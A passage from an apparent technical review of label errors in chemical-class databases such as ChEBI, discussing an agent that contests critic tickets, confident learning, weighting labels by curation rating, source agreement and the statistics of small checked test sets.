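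Melo and colleagues ran the system eight times on a benchmark of 1,230 small programs and compared the tickets with the hidden correct labels. The agent changed its rules to remove 665 findings that the critic had called false alarms. Of these, 568 were false alarms and 97 were real flaws, so about 15% of the repairs made the rules worse, just as fitting a condition to a wrong label does. Of the 159 tickets for missed flaws, 61% were right.

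In all eight runs, the agent's selective repairs gave a higher F1 than either ignoring every ticket or obeying every one. This is the best evidence here that a model can usefully resist some of its feedback. But the benefit may not have come from contesting verdicts, because the agent could also leave a ticket open. Runs without false-alarm tickets, where the agent had no chance to contest them, scored lower on average, but with five such runs the difference was not statistically significant.

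Under this procedure, a persuasive but mistaken argument can overturn a correct verdict. Melo and colleagues suggest requiring independent critics to agree before a ticket is opened. For database labels, a contested case could go to a curator instead.

### Confident learning

Researchers had automatic methods for finding wrong labels well before language models wrote classifiers. The best known is confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, developed for classifiers that return probabilities:

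1. Split the data into parts. Predict the labels in each part with a classifier trained on the others, so that no prediction comes from a classifier that has seen that example's label.
2. For each class, take the average probability that the classifier gives to the class among examples labelled with it. This average is the threshold for the class.
3. If an example with a different label reaches that threshold, count it as a probable member of the class. If it reaches several thresholds, use the class with the highest probability.
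4. Use the counts to estimate how many labels of each kind are wrong, then remove the most suspicious examples and train again.

For example, suppose the classifier gives molecules labelled as cations an average probability of 0.80 of being cations. If it gives a molecule labelled as a non-cation a probability of 0.85 of being a cation, that label is suspect. Using a separate threshold for each class compensates for the classifier being more confident about some classes than others.

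The theory assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on an example's true class. ChEBI's errors do not fit this assumption, because small charged amines were missing from the cation class more often than many other cations.

Larson and Leach show how much systematic errors can matter. They applied confident learning to the 40,000 test pages in their collection, using eleven different models. Their own review had found that 11.8% of the labels were wrong or doubtful, but confident learning estimated only 2.0 to 6.0%, and it flagged only 10.5 to 22.8% of the bad labels. Flagging every page where the model's prediction differed from the label found more of them, 23.5 to 38.4%, and about 38 to 53% of the pages flagged this way had bad labels.

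The most accurate model found the fewest bad labels. Most of the mislabelled letters that the team could reassign were memos, and a model trained on thousands of such pages learns to classify them as letters. Placeholder pages that read "image not available" are another example. They are usually labelled as advertisements in the collection, and all 45 classifiers trained on the original labels predicted "advertisement" for all 54 placeholders in the test set, including 11 with other labels.

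A newer method from Li and colleagues can find many wrong labels even after a network has learned them. It examines how each example would change the network's parameters and tests whether another label would fit that pattern better. On the two datasets with 40% label noise, it found 31 to 72% of the wrong labels, and 94 to 98% of the labels it flagged were wrong. Ordinary code has no such parameters, so the method would only work on a neural network trained on the same data.

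Confident learning could be adapted to classifier programs by writing several programs from different parts of the data and using the share that accept a molecule as the probability that it belongs to the class. That would help with random label errors but not with systematic ones, which all the programs might reproduce. A program written from the class definition alone would not pick up these errors, because it doesn't use the labels.

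### Curation ratings and agreement between sources

Some databases, such as ChEBI with its star ratings, already indicate which labels deserve more trust. Mungall and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, keeping the imported two-star entries and telling the model to give them less weight when they do not fit. Like the "use-the-force" warning, this instruction would not change how the score is calculated, so it may be better to weight the labels in the score itself.

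Suppose a class has 20 three-star members and 40 two-star members, and the database omits another 15 two-star molecules that belong. A correct program has an F1 of 120/135, or 0.89. If each two-star entry counts a quarter as much as a three-star entry, the true positives total 30 and the false positives 3.75, so the F1 rises to 0.94. A loop with a threshold of 0.9 would then accept the correct program instead of asking the model to revise it. The weights have this effect only if the errors are concentrated in the two-star entries, and they also reduce the influence of correct two-star labels.

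Another option is to keep only the labels on which several sources agree. Mungall and colleagues consider combining ChEBI with the neural network Chebifier and with ClassyFire, an older system of hand-written chemical rules. They warn that these sources are not independent. ChEBI's curators use ClassyFire to help classify molecules, and Chebifier was trained on ChEBI, so a mistake in one is likely to appear in the others.

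Suppose each source is wrong on 5% of yes-or-no labels. If their errors are independent, only about 0.015% of the labels on which all three agree are wrong. If the other two sources both copy half of ChEBI's errors, the figure is about 2.8%, almost 200 times as high. In that case the filter also discards nearly four correct labels for every wrong one, and many of those correct labels probably belong to unusual molecules, which are the most useful examples for improving the program.

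### A small test set with checked labels

A test set with checked labels would show whether revision is making programs better or worse, even if the training labels stay as they are. On FOLIO, three language models scored 50.9%, 48.4% and 47.5% against the original answers. After Brunello and colleagues corrected the answers, the models scored 74.2%, 61.5% and 58.5%, and the first model's lead over the second grew from 2.5 to 12.7 percentage points. Part of the change may have come from the prompts, because the models also received corrected lists of the logical symbols to use.

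People should choose which labels to check without favouring any of the classifier programs. If they recheck only the cases where one program's output differs from the label, every correction raises that program's score, while another program's correct outputs still count as errors where the labels are wrong. The checked examples also have to stay out of the revision loop.

The size of the test set limits how precisely it can measure a program. Hoeffding's inequality, which Diochnos uses to analyse learning from noisy labels, gives a simple guarantee. With n randomly chosen and correctly labelled examples, the measured error rate is within

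√[ln(2/δ) / (2n)]

of the true rate, except with probability δ. For δ = 5%, the margin is 13.6 percentage points with 100 examples, 4.3 with 1,000 and 1.4 with 10,000.

Random sampling works badly for rare classes. A typical class in C3PO has about 18 labelled members among 35,575 test structures, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain one member or none. It makes more sense to check every test molecule that the database or any compared program places in the class. If that came to 50 molecules per class, checking 20 classes at five minutes per molecule would take about 83 hours. This would still miss members that neither the database nor any program places in the class, so measured recall would be somewhat too high.

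A comparison of two programs depends only on the molecules they classify differently. If there are five such molecules and the same program is right on all of them, the result could still be luck (p = 0.06 in a two-sided test). Six out of six would be significant at the usual 5% level, as would 15 out of 20.

Adding up the differences from 20 classes gives a larger number, but one bad rule can cause all the differences within a class. A safer way to compare two methods of running the loop is to count the classes in which each does better. One method would have to do better in at least 15 of the 20.
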